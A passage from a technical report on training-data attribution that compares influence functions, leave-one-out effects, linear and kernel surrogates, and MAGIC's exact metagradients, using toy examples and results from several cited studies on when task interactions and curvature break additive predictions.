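A linear surrogate is fitted around that point, because $p$ is the average weight of each task. If there are many tasks, each with a small share of the loss, and $F$ is nearly linear over the range of typical subsets, the coefficients should be close to $g/p$. The factor $2-p$ in the second-order result is the sum of the first two terms of the series $1/p = 1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots$, so the expansion gives 1.5 at $p = 1/2$ instead of 2. When only half the tasks are present, each makes up twice its usual share of the training loss, so adding or removing it has about twice the effect.

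For example, suppose each of ten tasks has a fixed number, and the target loss is the average of the numbers for the included tasks. A task whose number is 1 above the overall average has an influence score of 0.10, a leave-one-out effect of 0.11, and a coefficient of about 0.22 in a linear surrogate with $p = 1/2$. These three scores are in the same ratio for every other task, so all three methods rank the tasks identically.

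This also helps explain why the scores agreed in the breast-cancer test by Zhang and colleagues. Their subsets contained about 95% of the samples, so the factor $1/p$ was only 1.06, and each sample contributed a small share of the loss. The scores may not agree for a neural network trained on seven or ten very different tasks.

### Three tasks on which the methods disagree

A model with one parameter, $w$, is enough to show how far apart the scores can be. Let there be three training tasks with losses

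$$\ell_k(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - a_k)^2, \qquad a_1 = 1,\quad a_2 = -1,\quad a_3 = 0,$$

and let the target loss be $\frac{1}{2}w^2$. Task 1 pulls the parameter towards 1, task 2 pulls it towards −1, and task 3 pulls it towards 0, which is the right answer for the target. Training sets $w$ to the average of $a_k$ over the included tasks.

There are seven non-empty subsets. The empty subset has no defined loss because the total weight would be zero. The last column gives the predictions of the linear surrogate that best fits the seven results, with every subset counting equally.

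| Tasks included | Trained $w$ | Target loss | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 2 | −1 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/16 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 3 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 2, 3 | −1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | −1/16 |

With all three tasks, $w = 0$ and the target loss is at its minimum. The target gradient is therefore zero, and so is every influence score.

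Removing task 1 moves $w$ to $-1/2$ and raises the loss to 1/8, so its leave-one-out effect is −1/8. Task 2 has the same effect by symmetry. Removing task 3 changes nothing, because tasks 1 and 2 still balance each other.

The best linear surrogate has an intercept of 1/2 and coefficients of −1/8, −1/8 and −5/16. It explains about 54% of the variance in the seven losses. Its prediction for the full set is negative, which is impossible for this loss.

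| Task | Influence score | Leave-one-out effect | Linear coefficient, $p = 0.5$ | Linear coefficient, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.133 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.133 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.313 | −0.071 |

(For both values of $p$, the fit leaves out the empty subset.)

The influence scores give no reason to prefer any task. The leave-one-out effects make task 3 look useless, while the surrogate at $p = 0.5$ ranks it as the most helpful. Task 3 ranks first there because it is very useful when only one of the other tasks is present. For instance, adding it to task 1 alone cuts the loss from 1/2 to 1/8. At $p = 0.9$ that situation is rare, and task 3 drops to last place.

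Removing tasks 1 and 2 together leaves the model to train on task 3 alone, so $w$ stays at 0 and the loss doesn't change. The leave-one-out effects and the linear coefficients at $p = 0.5$ both add up to −1/4, so both wrongly predict that the loss will rise by 1/4. The influence scores correctly predict no change, but only because they predict no change for every removal.

The theorem's approximation also does badly here. The interaction matrix is

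$$H_s = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rows add up to zero, as they should when $g = 0$. At $p = 1/2$, Proposition 3.1 without its error term would make all three linear coefficients zero. The actual coefficients come mostly from the higher-order effects that the expansion ignores and, to a small extent, from leaving out the empty subset. The largest singular value of $H_s$ is 2/9, so the main term in Corollary 3.2 is about 0.50. The distance between the coefficients and the influence scores is 0.36, so the inequality holds even though the two methods give unrelated results on this example.

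Zhang and colleagues also derive the error that remains after the best linear fit. In the quadratic approximation, their expression simplifies to

$$p^2(1-p)^2\sum_{j<k} h_{jk}^2.$$

Only the interactions between different tasks contribute to the error, because a straight line fits a task's own curvature exactly when its weight can only be 0 or 1. For the three tasks at $p = 1/2$, the formula gives a mean squared error of 0.0008. The actual error over the seven subsets is 0.020, about 26 times as large. Removing one of three tasks is too large a change to predict from the slopes and curvature at the full set.

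### Two ways of giving a task a weight of 0.9

Even without the approximation, influence scores and linear coefficients are slopes of different functions. Marichal and Mathonet prove that the coefficient of the best linear fit equals the slope of the multilinear extension of $F$ at the point where every weight is $p$. The multilinear extension uses averaging to extend $F$ from whole subsets to weights between 0 and 1. At $s_k = 0.9$, its value is the average loss when task $k$ is present in 90% of training runs. In the function behind the influence score, $s_k = 0.9$ means that task $k$ is present in every run but counts nine tenths as much.

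The two functions agree when every weight is 0 or 1, but they can differ in between. In the original café example, giving the new receipts nine tenths of their weight raised the target loss by 0.0102. Leaving them out of a tenth of all runs would raise the average loss by a tenth of 0.122, or 0.0122. In the three-task example, the slope for task 1 at the full set is 0 on one function and −1/8 on the other.

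The multilinear extension is linear in each task's weight, so a task's coefficient can change with $p$ only if tasks interact. Averaging the coefficient over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the task's Shapley value, another measure of contribution from game theory. Saunshi and colleagues note that an arbitrary function could behave very differently at $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$. They expect trained networks to be more stable, since a model probably doesn't change much when its training set grows by 20%. That is reasonable when the training set contains thousands of similar examples, but less so when it contains a few different tasks.

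### Evidence on curvature and interactions

Zhang and colleagues tested the role of curvature with a two-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic. They tracked the trace of the training loss's Hessian, which measures total curvature, and the LDS, which measures how well a linear surrogate predicts the results of training on subsets. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the trace rose throughout training and the LDS eventually fell to 0.01. With either of two training methods that favour flatter minima, the trace stayed under control and the LDS remained fairly steady.

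This is useful evidence about when linear surrogates fail, but it doesn't test the theorem directly. The experiment measures $H$, the curvature with respect to the model's parameters, while the theorem concerns $H_s$, the curvature with respect to the task weights. One can be large when the other is small. The influence formula contains the inverse of $H$, so all else equal, higher curvature would make the model respond less to a change in task weights. Sharper minima might also make the results vary more between random seeds, which would lower the LDS even if the effects were additive.

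Their illustration of nonlinearity has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't test whether training points interact. They trained a small classifier on a fixed set of points plus one extra point, moved that point along a path near the decision boundary, and recorded the prediction for a test point. The prediction changed abruptly along the path. But each position on the path is a separate candidate training point, and each training set contained exactly one candidate, so a linear surrogate with a separate coefficient for each candidate could match every result. The abrupt change shows only that the location of a training point can have a nonlinear effect.

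### Being additive and being the best linear fit

The argument shows that a sum of fixed scores can't represent interactions between tasks. It also gives a plausible reason why linear surrogates and influence functions would rank tasks similarly when each task has a small effect and $F$ is nearly linear over the relevant subsets. It doesn't show that the influence scores computed in practice equal the coefficients of the best linear fit. Those scores define an additive predictor, but there are infinitely many additive predictors, and most of them fit badly.

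The best linear surrogate has the smallest average squared error of any additive predictor on the subsets used to define it, but an influence score has no such guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the score is the exact derivative of $F$, so it does not cover errors from damping, a poor solver or unfinished training.

The same paper's tests on whole tasks suggest that the two methods don't give the same scores in practice. In all five settings, the linear surrogate had a higher average LDS than influence functions. If the scores differed only by a constant positive factor, their LDS values would be identical. Interactions alone can't explain this gap, because they limit both methods.

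Heidari and colleagues limit their criticism to influence scores that are computed once and reused for every subset. Recomputing the scores after each change to the training set can reveal interactions, but it requires retraining the model each time. In the three-task example, removing task 1 moves the model to $w = -1/2$. The influence score of task 2 then changes from 0 to +1/8, and that of task 3 from 0 to −1/8. Task 2 now looks harmful because task 1 no longer balances it, and task 3 looks helpful because it pulls the model back towards 0.

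Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, avoid the retraining by adding a second-order term. They keep the usual estimate of how the parameters move but include the curvature of the target loss. In this report's notation for tasks, with $u_k = H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k(\hat W)$, the estimated change in target loss from removing a group $S$ is

$$\frac{1}{K}\nabla\ell_{\text{test}}^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,u_S^\top \nabla^2\ell_{\text{test}}\,u_S, \qquad u_S = \sum_{k \in S} u_k.$$

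The first term is the sum of influence scores, with the sign reversed for removal. Expanding the second gives one term for each pair of tasks in the group. A pair's term is positive when removing the two tasks would move the model in directions that affect the target similarly, and negative when the moves oppose each other.

For the three tasks, this estimate predicts that removing task 1 or task 2 alone raises the loss by 1/18 and that removing both leaves it unchanged. The predicted individual effects are less than half their true size of 1/8 because the method still underestimates how far the parameter moves. But it correctly predicts which way each removal moves the parameter and that the two moves cancel.

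A more accurate inverse Hessian would not have produced this result. The training loss in the example is quadratic, its Hessian is exactly 1, and the model is at its minimum, so the ordinary influence scores are exact derivatives. They are zero because the target loss is flat there. Heo and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier second-order method that improved only the estimate of how the parameters move. When the target gradient is zero, the score is zero no matter how accurate that estimate is.

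## The view that exact derivatives work and approximations are at fault

In the three-task example, even an exact derivative did not indicate the effect of removing a task. Ilyas and Engstrom, however, attribute the usual failures of influence functions on neural networks to poor approximations. Their method, MAGIC, computes the derivative exactly by working back through every step of training. MAGIC's scores almost perfectly predicted the effect of removing a small random part of the training data.

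### Differentiating through training

Let $\theta_t$ be the state of training before step $t$. It contains the parameters and anything the optimizer keeps between steps, such as running averages of past gradients. Each step computes the next state from the current one and the weights on the data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = h_t(\theta_t, s).$$

Each example's gradient is multiplied by its weight, so the final target loss is a function of the weights that a computer can differentiate. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) use "metagradient" for the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to any choice made before training, such as the learning rate. When the choice is each example's weight, the metagradient is the influence function.

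The calculation runs backwards from the trained model. Let $a_t$ be the rate at which the final target loss changes with the state $\theta_t$. Then

$$a_T = \nabla \ell_{\text{test}}(\theta_T), \qquad a_t = \Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \theta_t}\Big)^{\!\top} a_{t+1}, \qquad \text{metagradient} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s}\Big)^{\!\top} a_{t+1}.$$

Nothing here requires an inverse Hessian.

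Suppose a café's model learns only the price of a coffee. It starts from 0, and each step moves its price halfway towards the price on one receipt. A receipt for 4 moves it to 2, and then a receipt for 3 moves it to 2.5. The target is a bill of 3, so the loss is 0.125 and its slope with respect to the final price is −0.5. The second receipt moved the price by 0.5, so its score is −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. Half of any change made at the first step survives the second, so the slope with respect to the price after the first step is −0.25. The first receipt moved the price by 2, so its score is −0.25 × 2 = −0.5.

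Both scores are exact derivatives, but the leave-one-out effects are −1 for the first receipt and −0.375 for the second. An exact derivative gives the correct slope, but that slope doesn't necessarily predict the effect of removing a receipt. The scores also depend on the order of the data. If the receipts were in the reverse order, the receipt for 4 would score −0.31 and the receipt for 3 would score −0.19.

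A task's score is the sum of its examples' scores, as before. Researchers can also put weights directly on larger units, as *GUILD* (2026) does with the trajectories used to train a policy by imitation. Unlike the training loss defined at the start of this report, MAGIC's loss isn't divided by the total weight. Removing an example therefore shrinks the gradient of its batch, and the scores don't need to sum to zero.

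### Replaying training

Differentiating backwards through training requires every training state in reverse order. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that naive differentiation would store terabytes of intermediate results even for a model trained on MNIST. Storing only the state at each step takes much less space, but still too much for a large model. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. It divides training into segments and saves the state at the start of each, then divides the last segment in the same way, and repeats this until the last segment's states fit in memory. After differentiating through those steps, it deletes their states and moves back to the previous segment.

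For $T$ steps of training, REPLAY stores on the order of $\log T$ states and recomputes on the order of $T \log T$ steps. The version in *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), stores more states, on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, but keeps the computation proportional to $T$.

In practice, computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, partly because REPLAY has to differentiate through each training step, including its backward pass. Every new target needs its own replay, whereas the compute needed for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows with the number of targets. This matters less for task scores, because the average loss on a target task is a single number, however many test questions it covers, so one replay scores every training task against it. With 20 training tasks, that takes as much compute as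 three to five training runs, compared with 21 for measuring the leave-one-out effects.

### Why the seed and data order are fixed

REPLAY only works if rerunning a segment produces exactly the same states, so the random choices in training have to be fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom also fix them because someone who asks why a particular model behaves as it does wants to know how that model would have turned out with different data. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution.

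A perfect method for single models would also answer the usual question about the average run, because one could average its predictions over many seeds. But a method could perfectly predict the average effect of removing an example and still be wrong about any particular run.

### Smooth training

Exact derivatives are of little use if they change abruptly. Doubling a small increase in an example's weight should roughly double the resulting change in loss. Engstrom and colleagues call training metasmooth when it behaves this way. Standard training often isn't metasmooth, and when they applied REPLAY to it, many metagradients were infinite or didn't help optimization.

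The smoothness measure compares three models: one trained on the original data, one trained with a small change to the data, and one trained with twice that change. It checks whether each parameter moved in the same direction over the first half of the change as over the second. The score is the average agreement, weighted by how far each parameter moved, and lies between −1 and 1.

For ResNet-9, wider layers, a scaled-down final layer and batch normalization before the activation functions all made training smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. The Adam optimizer divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so researchers also add a small constant under the root. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training were enough to make the rest of training smooth, although the scores then leave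 out the data used in those steps.

Ilyas and Engstrom concede to the critics that when training isn't smooth, no additive method can predict its results well. But they claim that one can often find a similar training procedure for which a linear prediction works.

### Results with small random removals

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed and order, and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. With 1% removed, the LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, up from 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure, while TRAK's and EK-FAC's were wrong by orders of magnitude.

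Quirke and colleagues wrote their own implementation and tested it on GPT-2 fine-tuned on encyclopedia text, using 50 targets and 400 retrained models. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates the same backward calculation in a few segments, reached 0.39, and EK-FAC reached 0.26.

These results suggest that linearity is not the main fault, because MAGIC's predictor is linear, like those of EK-FAC and TRAK. If interactions had caused those methods' low scores, MAGIC would have scored low too.

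However, the argument only covers the removals tested, and removing a random 1% of the data is an easy test for a linear predictor. In the quadratic approximation from the previous section, the variance from separate effects is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and the variance from pairwise interactions to $p^2(1-p)^2$. If the separate effects stay the same size, the ratio of interaction variance to separate-effect variance is about 25 times smaller when 1% of the data is removed than when half is.

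Accuracy did fall when Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. They attribute this to the curvature of $F$, which is the critics' explanation as well. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, give exact figures for two similar experiments, each with 300 retrained models per removal size:

| Model and data | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
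| ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The image classifier started from random parameters and trained for 2,000 steps. The language model was already pretrained and took only 256 steps at a very low learning rate, so its parameters probably moved too little for curvature to matter. Near-perfect results for light fine-tuning may not hold for training from scratch.

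The comparison with earlier methods is also somewhat unfair, because those methods estimate the average effect over seeds and this test uses one seed. Even a perfect estimate of the average might score poorly. The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 therefore reflects both a different target and a better derivative. The concrete-strength experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged unrolled derivatives over many seeds, so it is better evidence about the average run, but the network was very small.

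Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, objects that extra computation cannot reduce the error of an additive predictor. The error becomes unreasonable once enough data is missing, and tests that use random removals may miss the cases people care about most, such as deleting many closely related examples. Deleting a whole task is one such case. Gunn proposes adding higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion, estimated from derivatives in random directions. This can make the error arbitrarily small if the terms shrink fast enough. So far, the evidence that they do comes from a minimal set of experiments with a tiny language model.

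### Many targets at once

MAGIC needs a lot of compute to produce separate scores for hundreds of test examples. Chen and colleagues reduce the compute by using the fact that differentiation is linear. If the backward pass starts from a weighted sum of the test examples' gradients, it returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. A researcher can therefore measure a few well-chosen combinations and estimate each test example's scores from those. Each replay also needs a forward pass to determine how much of each measurement belongs to each test example.

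The best combinations depend on the goal. On CIFAR-10, a quarter of the test images accounted for 99% of the total squared influence. A method called MAGE recovers the large influence scores accurately but gives little information about the images with the smallest scores. Another method, SPELL, gives every target similar importance, which suits the LDS better.

With 1% of the data removed and 50 replays for 500 test images, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.34, compared with 0.22 from running MAGIC on 50 of the images and estimating the rest from those. With 100 replays SPELL reached 0.45, and for the language model its LDS rose from 0.39 to 0.55. Using fewer replays loses much of MAGIC's advantage, since a separate replay for each target gave 0.91 for the images and 0.995 for the language model.

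### Errors that grow during training

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the sources of error in other methods that follow the course of training. Most of these methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but researchers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW, then tested it and the SGD formula by leaving one example out of a single training step and continuing the run. The table gives the Spearman correlations between each formula's predictions and the actual effects.

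| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network on MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 on encyclopedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 on encyclopedia text | $10^{-5}$ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on instructions | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on instructions | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

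Using the right optimizer helped every time, which supports the view that poor approximations are at fault, but a large error remained at high learning rates. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the linear approximation, whose errors grow with step size and build up over later steps. On MNIST, the formula ranked examples within a single step near the end of training almost perfectly at every learning rate they tried, but it did much worse for examples used early on.

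They also derived an estimate of this error that doesn't require retraining, and it correlated with the actual error at between 0.83 and 0.89. Their analysis centres on a method that approximates the curvature at each step, so linearity may not explain all of the remaining error. They did not analyse MAGIC.

The same pattern appeared when they used the scores to choose examples during training. Looking more steps ahead captures more of an example's later effects but adds error. On MNIST, the best number of steps rose from 5 to 25 as the learning rate fell from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$.

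### Attribution over a full training run

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training data was web text. The other half was four families of arithmetic data: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures in words, and code traces. Each family counts as a training task in this report. The models practised multiplying and then adding, and were tested on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying.

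When Lee and colleagues computed attribution scores over the full 30,518-step training run of a model with 86 million parameters, 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as it went backwards, and even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$ over the run, far beyond the limit of about $10^{38}$ for ordinary 32-bit numbers. They then capped the size of the derivative during the backward pass. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from just 12 retrained subsets, so neither differs clearly from zero. Capped scores are also not exact derivatives, so this result doesn't show how well exact derivatives would have done.

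Results were much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues copied a 152-million-parameter model at four points in training, trained each copy for 100 more steps, and scored only the data used in those steps. With 1% of this data removed, the median LDS was 0.99 in three of these 100-step windows and 0.86 in the fourth, which began as the model was starting to solve test problems. In windows at both model sizes, a plain dot product of gradients did little better than chance on the same retraining subsets.

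MAGIC failed over longer windows. For the smaller model with batches of 256 text blocks, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. This is a serious problem for the view that approximations are at fault, because MAGIC doesn't approximate the curvature and only 1% of the data was missing. The likely cause is that small differences compound until a straight line no longer describes how the run responds to missing data, though rounding errors may contribute. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, since Chen and colleagues got an LDS of 0.91 over 2,000 steps with a smooth image classifier. Batch size seems to matter too. Batches of 64 blocks gave an LDS of 0.08, but they also required more steps, so the experiments can't separate the two effects.

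### From single blocks to whole families

Scores for single blocks of text did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues trained on the same blocks with a different batch size, optimizer or damping constant, the new ranking of the blocks never had a correlation above 0.09 with the original. Changing the seed gave similar results. Estimating average effects by averaging over seeds therefore takes a lot of compute. If the rankings from any two runs have a correlation of 0.05, it takes about 80 runs for their average to reach a correlation of 0.9 with the true average. Each metagradient takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so 80 of them take as much as 240 to 400 training runs.

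Patterns across families were more stable. Worked examples and isolated facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks. Their average scores were small and changed sign between windows.

Lee and colleagues measured each family's overall contribution by deleting it and retraining. They started from the point where the larger model solved 17 of the 200 problems and trained for eight passes over 25,600 blocks, with 3,200 of them missing. The table shows the average number of problems solved over three seeds. The other columns show a family's share of the most helpful or most harmful blocks divided by its share of the data, so a value of 1 is what chance would give.

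| Blocks removed | Problems solved | Among most helpful | Among most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 | 2.64 | 2.43 |
| Isolated facts | 126 | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| Code traces | 139 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Procedures in words | 144 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Web text | 163 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Random blocks | 148 | – | – |

The local scores correctly indicated which arithmetic families mattered most. The larger a family's share of the most helpful blocks, the more damage deleting it did. However, ranking four families at random would give the same order one time in 24, and the results for code traces and procedures in words did not differ significantly from random removal.

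The scores did not predict that the model would solve nothing without worked examples. They didn't even show that the family was helpful on balance, since its blocks were about as common among the most harmful as among the most helpful. A linear method predicts the effect of removing a family by adding up its scores, and here the predicted effect would have been small, with no consistent sign.

Part of the mismatch comes from the design of the experiment. The scores measured effects on loss over 100 steps, while the deletions lasted longer and were evaluated by correct answers. Worked examples were also the only family written in the format of the test, so without them the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic. A simpler explanation for the gain from removing web text is that it raised arithmetic's share of the data from 50% to 57%.

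## Tests on whole tasks: how much is lost to linearity

When influence scores fail to predict the effect of removing a whole task, the scores may be poor estimates, or the tasks may interact in ways that no fixed scores can represent. Comparing influence functions, a linear surrogate and a nonlinear surrogate on the same subsets can separate these causes. Influence functions and linear surrogates are both additive, so any difference between them comes from the quality of the scores. Only the nonlinear surrogate can represent interactions. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in five settings, using a kernel method called KernelSM as the nonlinear surrogate.

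### How the kernel surrogate works

KernelSM starts by drawing $m$ random subsets of the training tasks. It then estimates the result of training on each subset with a shortcut called GradEx. Let $W_0$ be the parameters of the starting model, such as a pretrained language model. GradEx treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters near that point:

$$f_W(x) \approx f_{W_0}(x) + \nabla f_{W_0}(x)^\top (W - W_0).$$

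The outputs and gradients at $W_0$ have to be computed only once. A random matrix $P$ compresses each gradient, as in TRAK. For each subset $s$, GradEx then looks for the compressed parameter change $Z$ that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in s} \ell\big(f_{W_0}(x) + (P\nabla f_{W_0}(x))^\top Z,\; y\big) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert Z \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu$ is a small penalty. For classification, this is a logistic regression with gradients as its inputs, which takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. Putting the solution into the same linear approximation for the target examples gives the estimated loss $\hat F(s)$. GradEx solves this problem afresh for every subset, so $\hat F$ can be nonlinear in the task weights even though the network is linear in its parameters.

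The next step is to fit a surrogate to these estimates by kernel ridge regression. A radial basis function measures how similar two subsets are:

$$k(s, s') = \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert s - s' \rVert^2\right).$$

The squared distance is simply the number of tasks that belong to one subset but not the other. The prediction for a new subset is a weighted sum of its similarities to the sampled ones:

$$g(s) = \sum_{i=1}^m \theta_i\, k(s^{(i)}, s), \qquad \theta = (\mathcal{K} + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat F,$$

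where $\mathcal{K}$ contains the similarities between the sampled subsets and $\hat F$ is the vector of their estimated losses. The constant $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the fit from following every irregularity in the data. The default settings are $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1/K$, where $K$ is the number of tasks.

With the French and cooking courses, a kernel surrogate fitted to all four subsets with these settings gives the following predictions:

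| Courses | Loss | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| French only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Cooking only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The kernel surrogate cuts the mean squared error from 0.0625 to 0.013. It retains 86% of each course's separate effect but only 61% of the interaction, because the penalty shrinks interactions more. This difference in shrinkage grows with the number of tasks. The kernel can represent any function of the subsets exactly, but fitting an interaction takes more evidence than fitting a separate effect.

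The kernel surrogate also needs data that include the interaction. Without the subset containing both courses, it would predict a loss of 0.79 for that subset, compared with a true loss of 0. Even the drop from 1 to 0.79 occurs because the formula has no intercept, so predictions move towards zero for subsets unlike those in the data, and not because the courses depend on each other.

To get a score for each task, Zhang and colleagues average the surrogate's predictions over random subsets that contain it. If tasks enter independently with probability $p$, this average is

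$$\mathbb{E}[g(s) \mid s_k = 1] = \mathbb{E}[g(s)] + (1-p)\,\beta_k,$$

where $\beta_k$ is task $k$'s coefficient in the best linear fit to $g$. The scores therefore rank tasks in the same order as a linear surrogate of the kernel surrogate would. Reducing $g$ to one score per task discards the interactions that the kernel was meant to capture.

*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks via Neural Tangent Kernel Surrogate* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already used a kernel surrogate to explain a network's predictions through its training examples, although Zhang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work on data attribution used one. The 2023 kernel measures the similarity between examples, and the surrogate approximates one trained network. It doesn't predict the result of training on a different subset, which is the problem KernelSM addresses.

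### The accuracy of the gradient shortcut

Zhang and colleagues measured how far GradEx's linear approximation was from the networks' actual outputs. The average relative error was 0.4% for robot tasks, 0.5% for prompts, 1.0% for CIFAR-10 and 2.4% for modular arithmetic. The last figure is slightly above the 2% limit given in the abstract.

These errors are small, but that doesn't directly show that GradEx can rank subsets correctly. If two subsets lead to losses that differ by only 1%, a 2% error could easily reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, when the approximation is good, GradEx finds parameters whose training loss is close to the lowest possible, but the theorem doesn't cover the loss on the target task. The LDS is a better test because it checks the whole method against actual results.

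### Estimation and interaction

The table shows the average LDS and its standard deviation over five runs. The estimation gap is the improvement in LDS from influence functions to the linear surrogate, and the interaction gap is the improvement from the linear surrogate to the kernel surrogate.

| Setting | Influence functions | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate | Estimation gap | Interaction gap |
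|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Modular quadratic | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Film-review prompts (SST-2) | 0.16 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Coin-flip prompts | 0.05 ± 0.10 | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Meta-World robot tasks | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

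On average, the estimation gap is 0.24 and the interaction gap is 0.08. An additive model therefore closes about three quarters of the distance between influence functions and the kernel surrogate, so most of that distance is not due to additivity.

The clearest case is the quadratic task, where influence functions scored 0.01, no better than chance, while the linear surrogate scored 0.44. The influence scores therefore didn't behave like a rescaled linear surrogate, as Proposition 3.1 might suggest they would. A sign error couldn't explain the difference, because it would have produced a score of −0.44.

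Other additive methods also did much better on this task. TracIn, which doesn't use curvature, reached 0.32. Bayesian influence functions reached 0.42, almost matching the linear surrogate, and they don't require retraining. They sample models near the trained one and measure how the training and target losses vary together, which avoids inverting the Hessian. They too describe only the neighbourhood of the trained model, so influence functions probably didn't fail just because they are local. A poor inverse-Hessian approximation is a plausible cause, and it is hard to rule out because the paper gives conflicting accounts of the solver. MAGIC's accuracy on small random removals also shows that a derivative can predict much better than these scores did, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test MAGIC.

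The interaction gap is less certain. If the methods' results are treated as independent, the gap is nearly five standard errors for the coin-flip prompts but only about 1.5 to 2.2 in the other four settings. The arithmetic and robot experiments used 40 of the 50 subsets to fit the surrogates, leaving ten unseen. With ten subsets, the Spearman correlation between unrelated rankings typically differs from zero by about a third. Averaging over five runs reduces this noise, and the kernel surrogate came out ahead in every setting, so the direction of the result is probably right, but its size is poorly known.

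In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe a 25% higher correlation with the "leave-one-out ground truth", but the results in the table are LDS values, which measure predictions for random subsets, not for the removal of single tasks. The 25% matches the average relative gain in LDS over the linear surrogate. Much of that gain comes from modular addition, where the LDS rose by two thirds, but only from 0.18 to 0.30.

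### Is the kernel's advantage really due to interactions?

The kernel surrogate also differs from the linear one in using a penalty to limit overfitting. Zhang and colleagues define the linear surrogate as an ordinary least-squares fit. In the arithmetic experiments, that fit has 26 coefficients, including the intercept, and only 40 data points. Each block of data is missing from about four of the 40 subsets, so its coefficient depends heavily on a few results. A linear surrogate with a penalty might do considerably better.

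The paper's own checks support this. Zhang and colleagues also tried polynomial kernels, and a polynomial kernel of degree 1 is just a linear surrogate with a penalty and no intercept. The table gives the residual errors they report:

| Setting | Ordinary linear surrogate | Degree-1 kernel | Degree-2 kernel | Radial basis function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
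| Prompts | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Robot tasks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In modular arithmetic, the degree-1 kernel achieves 77% of the reduction in error without representing any interactions. It achieves half for the prompts, but on CIFAR-10 most of the improvement comes from the nonlinear kernels.

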